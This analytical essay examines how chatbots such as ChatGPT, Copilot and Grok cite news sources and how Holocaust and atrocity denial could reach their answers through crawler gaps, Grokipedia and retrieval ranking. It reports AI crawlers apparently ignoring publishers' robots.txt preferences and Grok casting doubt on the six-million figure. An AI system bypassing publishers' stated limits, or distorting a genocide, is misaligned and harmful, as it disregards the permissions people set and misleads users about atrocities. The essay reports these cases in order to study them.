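BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* calls it a myth that newspapers appear less often in ChatGPT's answers when they block OpenAI's search crawler. The company drew on 4 million citations from 3,600 prompts across ten industries and checked the robots.txt files of leading news sites. It reports that 70.6% of the sites that block ChatGPT-User, and 82.4% of those that block OAI-SearchBot, still appeared among the citations. CNBC blocked both crawlers and appeared 1,298 times.

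BuzzStream's text may misdescribe these percentages. Its table labels them as the share of cited sites that block each crawler, and the numbers fit that label better. Together with the 88.2% for GPTBot, they match 12, 14 and 15 sites out of 17, as they would if BuzzStream had checked 17 cited news sites. The study would then show that most of the cited sites had blocks, but not how many sites with blocks went uncited.

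BuzzStream also reports that about 70% of the ChatGPT citations it analysed came from sites that block a retrieval crawler. That share is based on only about 5,600 citations, and large news sites are popular sources that often block crawlers. Nobody compared the sites' citations before and after they introduced a block, so CNBC might have appeared twice as often without a block.

BuzzStream concludes that AI bots are ignoring robots.txt, and some probably are. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that several chatbots seemed to bypass publishers' preferences. But OAI-SearchBot obeyed the rules when Liu and colleagues tested it. A chatbot can also cite a page without opening it because, as BuzzStream points out, ordinary search results supply a title, an address and a short extract.

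The amount of text a model receives is a better measure of denial's share than the number of links. Suppose ChatGPT cites a newspaper report on a massacre and an essay denying it, but receives only a 30-word extract of the report and all 3,000 words of the essay. Denial would make up 50% of the citations but 99% of the text.

Columbia Journalism Review found that the search tools often cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. When this happens, the newspaper loses credit but its reporting still reaches the user, so a drop in citations to one publisher doesn't necessarily mean that users get less text from reputable sources.

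A British comparison suggests blocks may have some effect. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT draws more on GB News and Al Jazeera than on the BBC, according to the references in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). The BBC was among the large sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. But licensing, ranking or the choice of questions could also explain why ChatGPT draws on the BBC less.

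### Grokipedia as an indirect route

A denial site can influence a chatbot's answer without being cited. An open encyclopedia could repeat the site's claims, and the chatbot could then cite the encyclopedia. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, is the obvious candidate.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia's sources with Wikipedia's. It lists low-quality sites that Grokipedia cites and Wikipedia cites at most once, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site InfoWars. Among the sites the study describes as anti-immigration, antisemitic or anti-Muslim, Grokipedia cites unz.com 227 times and VDARE 107 times. Grokipedia gives readers no warning about the reliability of these sources. Its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about the deaths of the Clintons' associates, cites InfoWars twice.

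An antisemitic site isn't necessarily a denial site, and these totals don't show how many of the citations appear in articles on the Holocaust or other atrocities. For denial claims to reach users this way, a chatbot would also have to retrieve one of those articles when somebody asked about the event. A researcher could test both steps by reading Grokipedia's articles on a few dozen massacres and asking chatbots about the same massacres.

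Denial claims that reached a chatbot through Grokipedia would be hard to detect from citations alone. A list of denial sites wouldn't include Grokipedia, so an audit could find no citations to denial sites even though the answer repeated their claims. Blocking the original denial site wouldn't keep the claims out either, because Grokipedia would already have its own version of the text.

### From a retrieved page to a denialist answer

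The way a search tool ranks pages can raise or lower the share of denial pages that reach the model. Suppose the tool finds 40 pages about a massacre, four of them (10%) from denial sites, and passes five to the model. If the ranking favours sites that many other sites link to, all five might be reputable. If it favours close matches to the user's words, and the user has typed a denial slogan, two of the five, or 40%, might be denial pages.

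In Alyukov and colleagues' study, nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, although the other chatbots answered the same prompts on the same day. The Pravda pages were equally available on the web, so the difference probably lay in how each company searched for, ranked or excluded them.

A company can also exclude a denial site altogether, which reduces that site's share to zero. Exclusion is harder when denial appears in newspapers and on social media, as it did in the Holodomor results. Companies can favour a few trusted sources, but Makhortykh warns that this narrows what people learn about the Holocaust. In his image searches, between 60% and 80% of the top results for "Holocaust" showed Auschwitz-Birkenau. Relying on a few big institutions would keep denial out of answers about Auschwitz, but chatbots might then have nothing to retrieve about less well-known places such as Liubar.

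Finally, a model's training affects how it uses the pages it retrieves. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used the links to support a false claim. Two-thirds of the others cautioned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation, but about a third presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". Treating a genocide this way would be a bad result even without outright denial, since many deniers want the appearance of an open debate.

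The user may not be able to trace the answer to a page. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Some of those claims may have come from the model's training or from pages the system retrieved but didn't cite.

A single shocking answer is hard to interpret. In May 2025, a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, how many Jews died in the Holocaust. According to Futurism, Grok replied that it was sceptical of the figure of six million without primary evidence, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. Under IHRA's definition, the answer falls between denial and distortion.

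That answer could have come from denial pages in Grok's training data or search results, xAI's instructions to the model, the model's later training, or something the user had written earlier. A company can change its instructions in minutes, which could alter thousands of answers even if nothing on the web changes.

If denial had gained a much larger share of the web's text on the Holocaust, other chatbots trained on the same web should have started to give answers like Grok's. But the five models that Ulloa and colleagues tested, which didn't include Grok, answered 85 of 90 Holocaust questions correctly in November 2024, and their answers had hardly changed by March 2025. Grok's reply two months later therefore looks more like a problem with Grok than with the web. To show that denial pages were responsible, xAI would have to disclose what Grok retrieved, and someone would have to rerun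 the question without those pages.
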